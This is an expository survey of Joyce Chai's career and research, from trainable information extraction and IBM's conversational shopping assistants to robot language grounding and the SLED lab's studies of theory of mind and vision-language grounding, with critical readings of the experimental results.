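# Joyce Chai: career and research, from IBM to the University of Michigan

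## Duke and IBM: text extraction and trials with online shoppers

Joyce Y. Chai is a computer scientist who studies how machines can understand language in the setting where people use it. She is a professor at the University of Michigan, where she directs the Situated Language and Embodied Dialogue (SLED) research group. She works in natural language processing, the study of programs that interpret, produce or learn human language, and is a Fellow of the Association for Computational Linguistics. She says on her university page that she is fascinated by how physical experience and social interaction shape the way people learn and use language.

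Chai earned her doctorate at Duke University in North Carolina. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alan Wales Biermann* dates the degree to 1998 and lists her adviser as Biermann, who co-wrote most of her early papers. The computer science bibliography dblp shows that by 2000 she was publishing with colleagues at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in New York. She moved to Michigan State University in 2003 and, according to the Automotive Research Center's *Joyce Chai*, to the University of Michigan in 2019. From 2023 to 2025 she was also associate director of Michigan's institute for data and AI in society.

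Situated language is language whose meaning depends on the physical and social setting. Someone who read "Put that over there" in a letter, for example, couldn't tell what to move or where. Grounding means linking words to the things, properties or actions they refer to, such as finding the object meant by "that" and the place meant by "there". A dialogue system is a program that carries on a conversation with a person over several turns, so it can ask a question when grounding fails.

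Chai's first research dealt with text on a screen and involved no conversation or physical setting. Its central problem, which came up again at IBM, was how a program can work from a few words supplied by someone who is not an expert.

### Learning rules from job advertisements

Information extraction means pulling particular facts out of ordinary text, such as the employer, job title and location in a job advertisement, and storing them in a form that other programs can use. Several American research groups had such systems in the 1990s, but adapting one to a new subject was tedious because somebody had to study the new texts and work out all the ways writers might phrase the facts. At Duke, Chai, Biermann and Amit Bagga, another of Biermann's doctoral students, wanted any user to be able to adapt a system. Bagga and Chai briefly outlined the result in 1997 in *Duke's Trainable Information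 and Meaning Extraction System (Duke TIMES)*.

The user starts with a sample advertisement that the program has already split into noun, verb and prepositional phrases. In the sentence "DCR Inc. is looking for C programmers", for example, the user might mark "DCR Inc." and "programmers" as objects of interest and "is looking for" as the relation between them. The program then writes a rule to store the two objects and their relation whenever all three elements appear in a sentence. As it stands, this rule is almost useless because it doesn't match sentences that report the same kind of fact in different words, such as "IBM Corporation seeks job candidates in Louisville".

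To widen the rule, the program uses WordNet, an online dictionary that George Miller and colleagues built at Princeton. WordNet groups words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy of kinds. A programmer is a kind of engineer, an engineer a kind of person, a person a kind of life form, and a life form a kind of entity. Replacing "programmer" with one of these broader concepts makes the rule match more sentences, including more irrelevant ones.

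To see how far the program should generalize, Bagga and Chai trained it on 8, 16 and then 24 advertisements and tried seven fixed levels of generality in turn. But a single fixed level doesn't suit every search. Someone who wants only the jobs at DCR Inc. needs the company name to stay exact while the job title varies. In *The Use of Lexical Semantics in Information Extraction* (1997), Chai and Biermann used a structure they called a Generalization Tree to set the level for each part separately, based on the training texts and the user's input.

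The method begins by going too far. The program widens each noun in the rule to the top of its hierarchy, runs the rule over the training advertisements again, and has the user sort the matches into relevant and irrelevant. In Chai and Biermann's example, the concept "entity" picks up 17 matches:

| Word in the text | Matches | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| analyst | 5 | 4 |
| individual | 5 | 5 |
| candidate | 3 | 3 |
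| professional | 2 | 2 |
| participant | 1 | 0 |
| software | 1 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 17 are relevant, a rate of 82.3%. An important concept lower in the tree is "life form", which covers everything in the table except software and has a rate of 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. The program works from the bottom of the tree upwards, giving each concept the average of the rates below it, weighted by the number of matches. The rate for "entity" is therefore 16/17 of 87.5% plus 1/17 of zero.

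The user then sets a threshold. The program starts at the top of the tree and keeps the first concept on each branch whose rate reaches that threshold. A threshold of 80% gives "entity", and 85% gives the narrower "life form". Above 87.5%, the program goes further down and forms a union of smaller concepts, such as "adult" (which covers the professionals) and "applicant" (which covers the candidates). As the table shows, a threshold of 90% excludes the analysts but also four good matches.

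Chai and Biermann tested this on job titles. They trained the system on 24 advertisements from an online newsgroup, which produced 25 specific rules, then ran the widened rules on 85 advertisements not used in training. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct answers that it finds.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 81.3% |
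| 0.4 | 49.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.6 | 82.4% | 73.3% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 94.6% | 66.7% |

The trade looks like a good one. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 nearly triples precision and costs about 15 points of recall. (The two columns do not count quite the same thing: Chai and Biermann measured precision over individual extractions and recall over whole advertisements.)

Chai and Biermann's companion paper, *Corpus Based Statistical Generalization Tree in Rule Optimization*, reports weaker results from a larger test on 162 advertisements from the same newsgroup. With the threshold at its maximum, precision on job titles was 84.7% and recall 51.6%, so the system missed nearly half of them. When the system looked for six kinds of fact at once, including benefits and contact details, the best balance came at a threshold of 0.8, and raising it to 1.0 did not improve precision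 as expected. Chai and Biermann explained that 24 training texts were too few for so strict a threshold. This seems right, because a rate of 100% means little when it rests on two or three matches.

In the same test, 21 of the 162 postings were something other than job offers, such as requests for work. At high thresholds the rules extracted nothing from 20 of them, so the system could also serve as a filter. Chai and Biermann thought simple keyword matching would have done worse, since a résumé contains much the same words as a job advertisement.

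Some errors came from WordNet, which lists many senses for each word. The program used the first sense unless the user had specified otherwise. The first sense was correct for 91.7% of the main words in the training texts, but not for "opening", whose first sense is a gap, or "better", whose first sense is a kind of person. As a result, the program could mistake the requirement "5.0 or better" for a search for staff. It also missed "DCR Inc. is looking for Q/A people" because WordNet classifies "people" under groups rather than entities.

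*Two Dimensional Generalization in Information Extraction* (Chai, Biermann and Guinn, 1999) extended the idea to word order. From a single example, the program tried broader terms and rearrangements of the significant words, and kept the variants that worked. In *Evaluation of a Generic Lexical Semantic Resource in Information Extraction* (2000), Chai found that WordNet raised the system's F-measure, a combined score for precision and recall, from 65% to 72% when the training set was small. The benefit shrank with more training data, so the general dictionary was mainly a substitute for examples the user had not supplied.

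IBM supported this work before Chai joined the company. The 1997 papers acknowledge IBM fellowships, and the Duke system used two of IBM's electronic dictionaries.

### HappyAssistant

At IBM the user became a shopper. Around 2000, a customer who wanted a computer from a website usually had to click through menus or guess the right keywords, and both assume some command of the seller's vocabulary. Chai worked with a group at the Watson center that included Wlodek Zadrozny, Nanda Kambhatla, Veronika Horvath and Margo Stys-Budzikowska on an alternative, in which customers typed what they wanted in their own words and the program asked about the rest. Chai, Lin and colleagues (2001), in *The Role of a Natural Language Conversational Interface in Online Sales*, describe the prototype, HappyAssistant, and a trial of it. (Jimmy Lin was at MIT's AI laboratory.)

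The system used a hand-made word list to map expressions to concepts, so that "cheap", "inexpensive" and "reasonably priced" all counted as "affordable". A second hand-made file held the product rules, each of which linked a set of concepts to a product and had a weight. The rule for the ThinkPad 770 laptop listed three concepts (notebook, high-tech, fast) and had a weight of 0.9.

After each message, the program gave every rule a rank equal to the number of its concepts that the shopper had not yet mentioned. If the shopper had asked for a fast notebook, for example, the ThinkPad 770 rule had a rank of one because only "high-tech" was missing. When a rule reached rank zero, the program opened that product's page. If several rules reached zero, it chose the one with the highest weight. If none did, it chose the highest-weighted rule among those with the lowest rank and displayed the question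 attached to one of that rule's missing concepts. It also listed the partly matching products for the shopper to browse.

The program displayed open questions first, because one reply to an open question can bring in several concepts. For the concept "affordable", it began with "What are your financial constraints?" If it recognized nothing in the reply, it displayed a narrower question: "Is affordable price important to you?" In the published walkthrough, a shopper looking for a notebook for a consulting business replies that money is not important but performance is essential. The program drops affordability, adds high performance, and needs only one more exchange to settle on the ThinkPad 770.

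Chai and colleagues set the weights by hand for the study, but in real use the seller would control them. The weights were meant to reflect demand, supply and competition, and a company that wanted to promote one model could raise the weight of that model's rule. If two products fitted a request equally well, the system would send the shopper to the one the company preferred to sell.

For the trial, an independent agency recruited 17 people: five with limited internet experience, eight who rated themselves intermediate and four advanced. The trial compared the system with another organization's finished menu-driven site, which led shoppers through fixed questions with fixed answers. Each of the six shopping scenarios, such as finding a computer for a daughter's birthday, had two similar versions, one per system. Every participant got three scenarios at random.

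HappyAssistant took 63.2% fewer clicks and 33.3% less time on average, and participants preferred it two to one. (The results section of the paper puts the fall in clicks at 63.5%.) Both differences were statistically significant. The ease-of-use ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, are more interesting, because they split by experience:

| Internet experience | HappyAssistant | Menu system |
|---|---|---|
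| Limited | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Intermediate | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Advanced | 8.3 | 8.9 |

Beginners accounted for almost all of the gain in ease of use, while advanced users slightly preferred the menus. That fits the system's purpose quite well, but the groups were tiny. They also did different tasks because the scenarios were random. No beginner tried the fifth scenario, and no advanced user tried the first or the sixth.

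The click figure deserves less weight than its size suggests. Typing a full description and pressing "submit" counted as one click, and so did picking a single answer from a menu, so a typed interface would score better on this measure almost regardless of its quality. Time is the fairer test. Participants spent most of their time with HappyAssistant working out how to word the needs of an imaginary customer. Chai and colleagues expected real customers to be quicker, and they may well have been right, but the trial could not show it.

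The researchers also sat behind a divider at a linked monitor and could step in if the prototype hit a fatal error such as an endless loop. They did so in fewer than 5% of interactions, but a customer at home would have run into those failures, and a crash on a shop's website probably loses more goodwill than a few extra clicks.

The average query was 5.31 words long, and 85% of queries were lists of keywords or noun phrases like "moderately priced laptop". From this, Chai and colleagues concluded that, for online sales, managing the dialogue well matters more than being able to parse complicated sentences. The trial supports the emphasis on dialogue, since almost all participants liked the follow-up questions and the summaries of their requests. The evidence that parsing matters less is weaker, because the text box opened with the words "I'm looking for", which almost requires a noun phrase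 to follow, and people who had learned to search with keywords had little reason to write anything longer.

### Natural Language Assistant and MIND

The successor, Natural Language Assistant, was a more serious product. Chai, Horvath and colleagues describe its development in *A Conversational Interface for Online Shopping* (2001). To learn the customers' vocabulary, they first surveyed potential buyers online, asking what kind of notebook computer they wanted and what for. They received 705 responses in 30 days and took 195 keywords and phrases from them for the program.

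Their paper repeats the figures of 63% fewer clicks and 33% less time, but these apparently come from the HappyAssistant trial (though the paper lists 18 participants instead of 17), so they are not a second confirmation. In a new study, 34 people compared Natural Language Assistant with a menu system and a "directed dialogue" system, which led the customer along a fixed path. Across the two studies, 79% of participants preferred searching by dialogue. But the free-form Natural Language Assistant did not outperform the directed dialogue system. Ratings for navigation and for confidence in the answers showed no statistically significant difference among the three systems. Ratings for terminology did differ, slightly favoring the directed dialogue system, because it asked about the customer's life and plans for the computer, while Natural Language Assistant asked about technical features.

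This result is more informative than the first trial's. Letting people use their own words has limited benefit if the program replies in technical terms. Chai and colleagues began rewriting the questions around everyday use and having the program translate the answers into specifications. They also made it repeat the customer's last request on each page, since participants had wanted to know whether it had understood them. Other problems were harder to fix. For example, the program could recommend a laptop with a DVD drive but could not properly answer "What is DVD?"

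*Natural Language Assistant* (Chai, Horvath and colleagues, 2002) describes the later version, which combined a statistical parser (a program that learns from examples how to analyze sentences) with traditional rule-based methods. The aim was to meet the seller's requirements as well as the customer's needs. IBM piloted the system, which recommended laptops, on its website.

All of this work used typed text. Chai's last project at IBM, with Michelle Zhou, Shimei Pan and others, added pointing and a shared view of the screen. The project was the Responsive Information Architect, a system for looking up information through speech, gesture and graphics. Its test case was house-hunting on a map. *MIND* (short for Multimodal Interpretation for Natural Dialog) describes the component Chai worked on, which interpreted the user's input.

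MIND first analyzed speech and gesture separately, then combined them, then related the result to the conversation so far. At each stage it recorded the user's intention (such as looking up a fact or comparing things) and attention (the objects and attributes in question).

A user might point at the map and ask, "How much is this?" The finger lands near two houses and on the town of Irvington, which lies underneath them. Speech supplies the attribute, price, and the gesture supplies three candidates. The system highlights the two houses and asks which one the user means. "The green one" is enough of an answer if the program knows that the house's icon on the screen is green, whatever the color of the actual house.

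A later request in the same conversation is harder to interpret. The user points at a spot east of Irvington and asks for houses "with this style around here", so the system has to ground both "this" and "here" with only one gesture. MIND takes the place from the gesture and the style from the house just discussed, a Victorian, and returns seven Victorian houses in White Plains.

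## Michigan State, 2003 to 2019: annotated text and robot experiments

In 2004, a year after Chai moved to Michigan State, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave her a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career academics. Her group, Language and Interaction Research (LAIR), used NSF money for its work on both written text and robots. By 2014 the Office of Naval Research was also funding the robot studies, and by 2016 so was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through the University of California, Los Angeles. One NSF grant helped pay for a virtual world for language experiments that would be hard to arrange with physical robots, according to its abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants.

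By February 2018 Chai had supervised nine PhD students and more than twenty undergraduates, half of whom went on to graduate school, according to Michigan State University's *Joyce Chai awarded prestigious MSU faculty honor*. Her student Matthew Gerber later became a research assistant professor at the University of Virginia, according to the journal page for Gerber and Chai's *Semantic Role Labeling of Implicit Arguments for Nominal Predicates* (2012). Three more students, Rui Fang, Changsong Liu and Lanbo She, wrote an overview of the robot research with her. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2016) lists Fang as a research scientist at Thomson Reuters and Liu as a postdoctoral researcher in the lab; Lanbo She was still working on his doctorate.

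### Implicit arguments

In 2010 Gerber and Chai won the Best Long Paper Award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their paper was about information that a sentence leaves out because the reader can find it elsewhere in the text.

Linguists call the participants in an event its arguments. Shipping, for instance, has a shipper and a cargo. NomBank, a large collection of newspaper text annotated by hand, records the arguments of nouns like "shipping", but only those in the same sentence as the noun, and it omits many of these. *Beyond NomBank* (Gerber and Chai, 2010) gives the example of two companies that "produce market pulp, containerboard and white paper". The next sentence mentions a way of saving "shipping costs". Readers understand that the companies ship the pulp and paper, but NomBank lists no arguments for this use of "shipping". Gerber and Chai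 called these missing participants implicit arguments.

They chose ten nouns that are common in the news and usually appear with fewer arguments than the matching verbs: price, sale, investor, fund, loss, plan, investment, cost, bid and loan. For 1,253 uses of these nouns, they searched the current sentence and everything before it for the missing participants, called implicit arguments. NomBank's annotations alone filled 28.0% of the possible roles. Adding the implicit arguments raised this to 46.2%, a relative increase of 65%. For "bid" it rose from 26.9% to 72.0%. About 56% of the implicit arguments were in the same sentence as the noun, and most of the others were only a few sentences back, though the farthest was 46 sentences back.

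To find these arguments, the program considers candidate phrases for each empty role from the current sentence and the two before it. It also gathers other mentions of the same person or thing, because what that person or thing does elsewhere in the article is good evidence of its part in this event. In one test article, Olivetti denies breaking the rules on certain shipments, and the next sentence questions the legality of "these sales". The program correctly picked Olivetti as the seller. Other sentences had described the company as exporting and supplying goods, and exporters and suppliers tend to be sellers.

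The program learned some of these tendencies from a large news archive. Other software had marked the roles in the archive and linked mentions of the same entity, so Gerber and Chai could count how often one entity filled two given roles, *a* and *b*. They compared that with chance, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

P(*a*, *b*) is the share of all linked pairs that join *a* with *b*, and P(*a*) is the share that join *a* with any role. A high score means that whoever fills one role tends to fill the other. A logistic regression model combined the score with other clues, such as distance and the neighboring words, to estimate the probability that a candidate fits.

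Gerber and Chai trained the model on 816 uses of the ten nouns and tested it on another 437, which had 246 implicit arguments. The baseline was a rule that copied the argument from the nearest other use of the same word, so whoever "invested" in one sentence was also taken as the investor in a nearby "investment".

| | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rule | 48.4% | 18.3% | 26.5% |
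| Gerber and Chai's model | 44.5% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| Undergraduate annotator | | | 58.4% |

The model improved on the rule only in recall, finding more than twice as many arguments with slightly lower precision. F-measures for individual nouns ranged from 83.3% for "loss" to 15.4% for "fund", where the model repeatedly found nonexistent arguments for phrases like "mutual fund". But "loss" had only 12 implicit arguments in the test and "fund" had six, so neither figure is very reliable.

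The human score suggests that the task is hard. The undergraduate, a linguistics student, worked independently, and agreement with Gerber and Chai's annotation was 67% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The program's input also included NomBank's hand-made labels for the ordinary arguments, an advantage it would not have on new text. In the longer journal study, Gerber and Chai reported an F-measure of 50%, and implicit arguments added 71% to NomBank's coverage.

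### Common ground with a robot

At IBM, Chai's work on speech and gesture had used a map on a screen, so the program had an exact record of every object a user could point to. A robot instead relies on a camera and recognition software, which may label a can as a notebook or fail to label it. The person across the table sees a can, says "the can", and has no reason to suspect a problem. Common ground is what the partners in a conversation know and know that they share, and here it may not include even the objects in front of them. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Referential Grounding towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue* (2015), addressed this mismatch.

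The group first studied how people cope with the mismatch. One person saw a picture of some objects, while a partner saw only a crude version that computer vision software had produced from it. The first person had to teach the partner the objects' names. In one published conversation, the partner couldn't find a blue cup but offered "a square, it is blue". The first person accepted this and used the square as a landmark for the next object. Partners often volunteered descriptions like this.

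A 2014 experiment tested whether a robot should do the same. Chai, She and colleagues, in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, used a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and a table with ten everyday objects. Six of the objects had secret names, which a person had to teach the robot. Their sample conversation goes like this:

1. The person says that the green cup is called Bill. The program adds an entry to a graph of everything the person has described: type cup, color green, name Bill. A second graph holds what the camera has detected, including each object's color values and position. The program looks for the best overall match between the two graphs, and the robot points to the matching object and repeats the name.
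2. The person wants to name a blue can next, but begins with something easier and asks whether the robot sees a car. It does.
3. The person asks about a blue can behind the car. The camera has detected something blue there, but the software has labeled its type "unknown". The robot replies that it doesn't see a blue can, mentions the blue unknown object, points to it and asks whether this is the one.
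4. The person confirms this and gives the name, Mary. Only now does the program store the new facts: the unknown object is a can, its name is Mary, and it is behind the car.

The experiment tested the robot's reply in step 3. In half of the conversations, the robot described what it had detected in this way. In the other half, it gave only brief replies like "Got it" or "I don't see it". The researchers also controlled how many objects the robot failed to recognize. Twenty-four people from the campus each did four naming tasks, for a total of 96 conversations. A task ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes.

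| Objects not recognized | Robot's replies | Tasks the person thought complete | Correct names in those tasks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30% | Brief | 17 of 24 | 3.47 |
| 10% or 30% | Descriptive | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |
| 60% or 90% | Brief | 14 of 24 | 2.36 |
| 60% or 90% | Descriptive | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |

People were far more likely to think they had succeeded when the robot said little. When its recognition was poor and its replies were brief, they left satisfied even though it had fewer than half of the names right. Chai and her coauthors attribute this to replies like "Got it," which hide mistakes that a description would expose.

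That is plausible, but their data suggest there was also another cause. When the robot mentioned new objects, the program had more to keep track of, and it got worse at working out whether a phrase like "it" referred to something already mentioned. With poor recognition, its accuracy at this was 74.2% when replies were brief and 60.5% when they were descriptive. Some of the descriptive conversations may therefore have failed because the program misjudged these references, regardless of what the person had noticed.

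The evidence that descriptions lead to more correct names is also weaker than the evidence of false confidence. In the 96 automatic conversations, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and each average for the descriptive robot comes from only six conversations. The researchers then repeated the 53 unfinished tasks with a hidden person correcting the program's interpretation of language. In the 28 repeats that people thought complete, descriptive replies helped when recognition was poor (4.50 correct names against 3.25) and made little difference when it was good. But the same people were attempting these tasks for the second time. Chai and colleagues later reported the benefit in an overview without mentioning that it was significant only in these assisted runs.

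### Learning which perceptions to rely on

A robot with poor object recognition may still have a good sense of color. Liu and Chai (2015), in *Learning to Mediate Perceptual Differences in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, looked for a way to discover this from conversation. They kept the two graphs and scored each possible match between a described object *x* and a detected object *x′* as follows:

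score(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*A*) × Σ *αₐ* *fₐ*(*vₐ*, *v′ₐ*)

*A* is the number of attributes, such as type and color. For each attribute, *f* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the person's word *v* fits the camera's reading *v′*. The weight *α*, also from 0 to 1, sets how much that attribute counts. Positions relative to other objects had their own weights.

Suppose a person asks for the blue can, and the robot has detected a blue object that it labels "notebook" and a gray one that it labels "can". If type and color have equal weight, the two objects tie. If the weight for type drops to 0.45 and color stays at 0.9, the blue object wins easily.

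After each conversation the program received the correct matches and compared them with its own best guesses. It then solved a linear programming problem to find weights that would rank the correct answer as far above the wrong ones as possible, and moved its current weights halfway towards the solution. Liu and Chai tested this method on 147 conversations from the 2014 experiment, training on 20 at a time and averaging the results over 100 random selections.

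When the robot had failed to recognize most objects, the weight for object type fell from 1 to 0.45, while the weight for color stayed at 0.90. After five conversations, the program linked 53.8% of descriptions to the right object, up from 44.4%. When recognition was good, the weights hardly changed and accuracy stayed the same.

The method also worked for single words. Liu and Chai added red and green to the recorded colors, removed blue, and shifted every object 300 pixels to the left. The weight for "orange" dropped to 0.47 and the weight for "left" dropped to 0.19, but the weight for "blue" stayed at 0.97. A low weight can thus show which word needs relearning. When the program also revised its models of the affected words, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.7%.

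Liu and Chai acknowledge that they simulated the errors and assumed that the robot could get the correct answers by asking. That assumption seems doubtful given the 2014 experiment, in which people regularly believed the robot had understood when it hadn't. A robot that learned from their approval would sometimes adjust its weights in the wrong direction.

All of these scenes were very simple, which makes them good for testing causes because the researchers decide what the robot fails to recognize and know which object the person means. But the scenes can't show how often such failures happen in a real home, or whether the same methods would work in a cluttered room with people who change the subject. Chai and colleagues describe the simplified scenes as a starting point. They acknowledge that computer vision had improved enormously by 2016, but argue that it was still fragile in new places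 with too little training data, so people and robots would continue to see things differently. Their next step was to study language about more complicated scenes, such as kitchens.

### Learning verbs by asking questions

Commands are also difficult for robots because their controls accept only basic movements like "open gripper". In 2014 the group taught a robotic arm to stack blocks by talking it through the movements one at a time. The program stored the result, one block on top of another with the gripper open, rather than the sequence of movements, and planned its own movements the next time. A teacher taught "stack" in four steps, and the arm later completed the action in 20 new situations, taking about seven steps on average and 12 in one case.

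A weakness of this way of learning is that one demonstration doesn't show which results matter. *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to boil water and finishes by putting the pot on a heat pad. The robot asks whether the pot should always go there after boiling. The person says no, and the program leaves the heat pad out of the meaning of "boil". Given the same command later, the robot might ask whether the silver object on the table is a pot, and whether to leave it on the stove afterwards.

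Asking about everything would be tiresome, so She and Chai used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program typically lost one point for a yes-or-no question if the answer was yes and two if it was no. It lost 6.5 points for an open question such as "Which is the cup, can you show me?", because an earlier study had found that people ask yes-or-no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones. It gained 100 points for success. The program learned to estimate the long-run reward of each possible question or action and chose the one with the highest estimate.

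This experiment used no physical robot. Chai and She took 979 commands for kitchens and living rooms from an existing dataset, which paired each command with a correct sequence of actions. A simulated person answered the questions. They used 200 commands to teach the program when to ask, 600 to teach it the verbs and 179 to test it. They also added random noise to the program's information about the room to imitate unreliable sensors. The scores below measure the overlap between the changes the program's plan would make and the correct changes, where 1 is a perfect match.

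| Simulated sensors | Demonstrations only | With questions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 | 9.9% |
| Fairly reliable | 0.273 | 0.431 | 57.9% |
| Less reliable | 0.168 | 0.411 | 144.6% |
| Random | 0.163 | 0.347 | 112.9% |

She and Chai emphasize gains of 48% to 145% in noisy conditions, a range that includes a second measure of the action sequences. The larger percentages are high largely because the older method did so badly. Even with perfect sensors and questions, the score was below one half. The simulated person also knew the right answers, so the program could correct bad sensor readings whenever it asked a question. Asking real people would be less reliable, because they misunderstand questions and get bored.

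A fairer test of the reinforcement learning compares it with a fixed rule that kept asking until it ran out of questions. When sensing was fairly reliable, the rule needed an average of 7.8 questions to learn a verb and 6.8 to carry out a command. The learned strategy needed 4.7 and 3.7, and scored slightly higher (0.430 against 0.404). Asking at random scored only 0.113. So the program had learned something useful about when to ask, at least for a perfectly patient user.

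She and Chai planned to continue with real people online. They also noted that the program could describe the world only with a fixed list of properties and relations. It could learn "boil" because high temperature was on the list, but it could not have learned a verb whose result was missing, however many questions it asked.

Michigan State's College of Engineering named Chai a Withrow Distinguished Scholar in 2017, according to her Michigan State page. On February 6, 2018, she was one of ten faculty members to receive the university's William J. Beal Outstanding Faculty Award, for her research, teaching and outreach. By then she was on the editorial board of the journal *Computational Linguistics* and had been program co-chair of three major conferences in five years. She had also given a keynote to more than 300 women at the Michigan Celebration of Women in Computing. Her 2015 talk there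 was titled "Talking to R2D2".

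## The University of Michigan: the SLED lab and its experiments

Chai directs the SLED lab, belongs to the Michigan AI Lab and is affiliated with the university's Robotics Institute. She was program co-chair of the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in her field, and has served on the executive board of its North American chapter, NAACL. ACL (2021) named her a fellow, citing her "significant contributions to grounded natural language processing" and to "the interaction between language processing and robotics". Chai also lists two Outstanding Paper Awards with her students, one at EMNLP 2021 and one at ACL 2023, but doesn't name the papers.

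According to its *Research* page, SLED aims to build programs that take into account how people's use of language depends on their surroundings, their goals and what they understand of each other's abilities, knowledge and beliefs. Chai's robot experiments at Michigan State had mostly dealt with objects that a robot misperceived. At Michigan, the lab focused more on partners who know different things, and it used virtual worlds to control who knew what. It also tested whether models that learn from images and text connect words with the right things in a picture.

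Ziqiao (Martin) Ma worked on several of these studies. By 2024, Ma was in the fourth year of a doctorate with Chai, according to Ma's website. Cristian-Paul Bara and Sky CH-Wang led the lab's Minecraft study. CH-Wang worked on it as an undergraduate research assistant and had moved to Columbia University by the time it appeared. Another former member, Zekun "Anderson" Wang, studied how programs can learn language through interaction and received his master's degree in 2024, according to SLED's *Zekun "Anderson" Wang*.

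One National Science Foundation grant helped pay for four of the five main studies described here, all except the 2026 study. The Automotive Research Center at Michigan also supported two of them. In a separate robotics project, described in *Collaborative Task Planning and Learning through Language Communication in a Human-Robot Team* (Chai, 2022), Chai set out to connect dialogue with a robot's planning system so that a person and a robot could plan a task together.

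### MindCraft

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or intends. In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) studied it with a modified version of the video game Minecraft. Two players had to make a particular material, such as an emerald block, from the blocks around them. They could get new materials by hitting certain blocks or stacking two together, and each game required 7 to 11 such steps.

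Each player saw only part of the recipe. For example, only one might know how to make yellow wool, and only the other might know that it was used in making the emerald block. The players also had different tools, and each tool worked only on certain blocks. To finish, they had to share information and ask for help through the game's text chat.

About every 75 seconds, the game paused and each player answered three questions about what the players had already made, who knew how to make what, and what each player was making at that moment. The questions were paired, so if one player had to say whether their partner had made blue wool, the partner had to say whether they had made it themselves. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground. Most earlier studies had relied on outsiders to judge afterwards what people had been thinking.

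Twenty-nine people played 100 games, totaling more than 12 hours of play and 2,091 chat exchanges. Agreement about finished work stayed at around 80% throughout a game, since players could often see the results. Agreement about what a partner was currently making started at around 12% and rose above 60% by the end. Bara and colleagues concluded that players' beliefs about each other became more aligned the longer they worked together. But part of the rise may be because only a few steps remain near the end of a game, which makes the partner's task easier to guess.

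In a pilot of 32 games, the researchers varied whether the players had the same tools and the same recipe. Each row below covers eight games.

| Tools | Recipe | Average chat exchanges | Average minutes | Agreement on current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10 | 4:25 | 17.6% |
| Same | Different | 15 | 6:52 | 23.1% |
| Different | Same | 22 | 8:05 | 44.4% |
| Different | Different | 28 | 7:49 | 30.8% |

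Players who had everything they needed talked least and were worst at saying what their partner was doing. Different tools led to more talk than different recipes did, perhaps because a player can share a recipe once but has to ask for help whenever a block needs the partner's tool. Eight games is a small sample, though, and the number of exchanges varied widely within each group.

The researchers then trained neural networks to take one player's place and predict the partner's answers. Each network received that player's part of the recipe, plus the chat, video from the player's viewpoint, or both. The researchers tried both the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They used about 60 games for training, 20 for tuning and 20 for testing. For each kind of input, the table gives the better design's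 F-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, on the test games.

| What the network predicted | Chat | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.456 |
| Partner's knowledge | 0.490 | 0.491 | 0.488 |
| Partner's current task | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.070 |

Bara and colleagues concluded that the shared environment and visible actions do more than language to shape partners' understanding of each other. The scores support this for the question about finished tasks, but barely for the other two questions. Even for finished tasks, adding the chat lowered the Transformer's score from 0.536 to 0.439. The network still had the same video, so it was probably bad at using the chat. The small number of games also weakens the evidence. On the question about the partner's knowledge, every network scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on the tuning games but below 0.5 on the test games.

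The clearest result is that the networks failed at identifying the partner's current task, which had 21 possible answers. People got much better at this as a game went on, but the networks did not. The researchers suggested that a program should sometimes ask what its partner is doing. Success on the first question would have been weaker evidence of theory of mind, since a program could often answer it by tracking the blocks without considering anyone's beliefs.

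*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) built on MindCraft to study how partners work out a complete plan when each starts with only part of it.

### DOROTHIE

The lab also studied unequal knowledge in a driving simulator. Ma, VanDerPloeg and colleagues (2022), in *DOROTHIE*, told 40 participants that they would be talking to a self-driving car. In fact, a researcher controlled the car and replied through a synthetic voice. Participants had errands, such as buying groceries and taking them to a friend's new house, but the researcher didn't know where the house was. During the drive, a second researcher added fog, blocked a road or changed the errands.

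The 183 trials produced 8,415 utterances and 18.7 hours of driving data. When the road or weather changed, the person posing as the car explained more and asked for more help. When the errands changed, participants gave more instructions. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

Ma and colleagues trained a Transformer on these recordings to interpret what participants said and choose the car's next reply or movement. Removing the map and street names from its input did not worsen its performance, so it probably did little route planning. The test was also easier than real driving because the model received a correct record of all previous actions at every step and never had to recover from its own mistakes. *DriVLMe* (2024) used the same data for a driving agent built on a large language model.

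### World-to-Words

The lab tested vision-language models without a human partner. In *World-to-Words*, Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) required a model to fill in a word missing from an image's caption and draw a box around the object it referred to. The box was needed because a model could supply the right word while relying on the wrong object. For example, if the first "boat" is missing from a caption about a small yellow boat with two people and a larger white boat with six, a model could answer "boat" by relying on the white one. The box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered.

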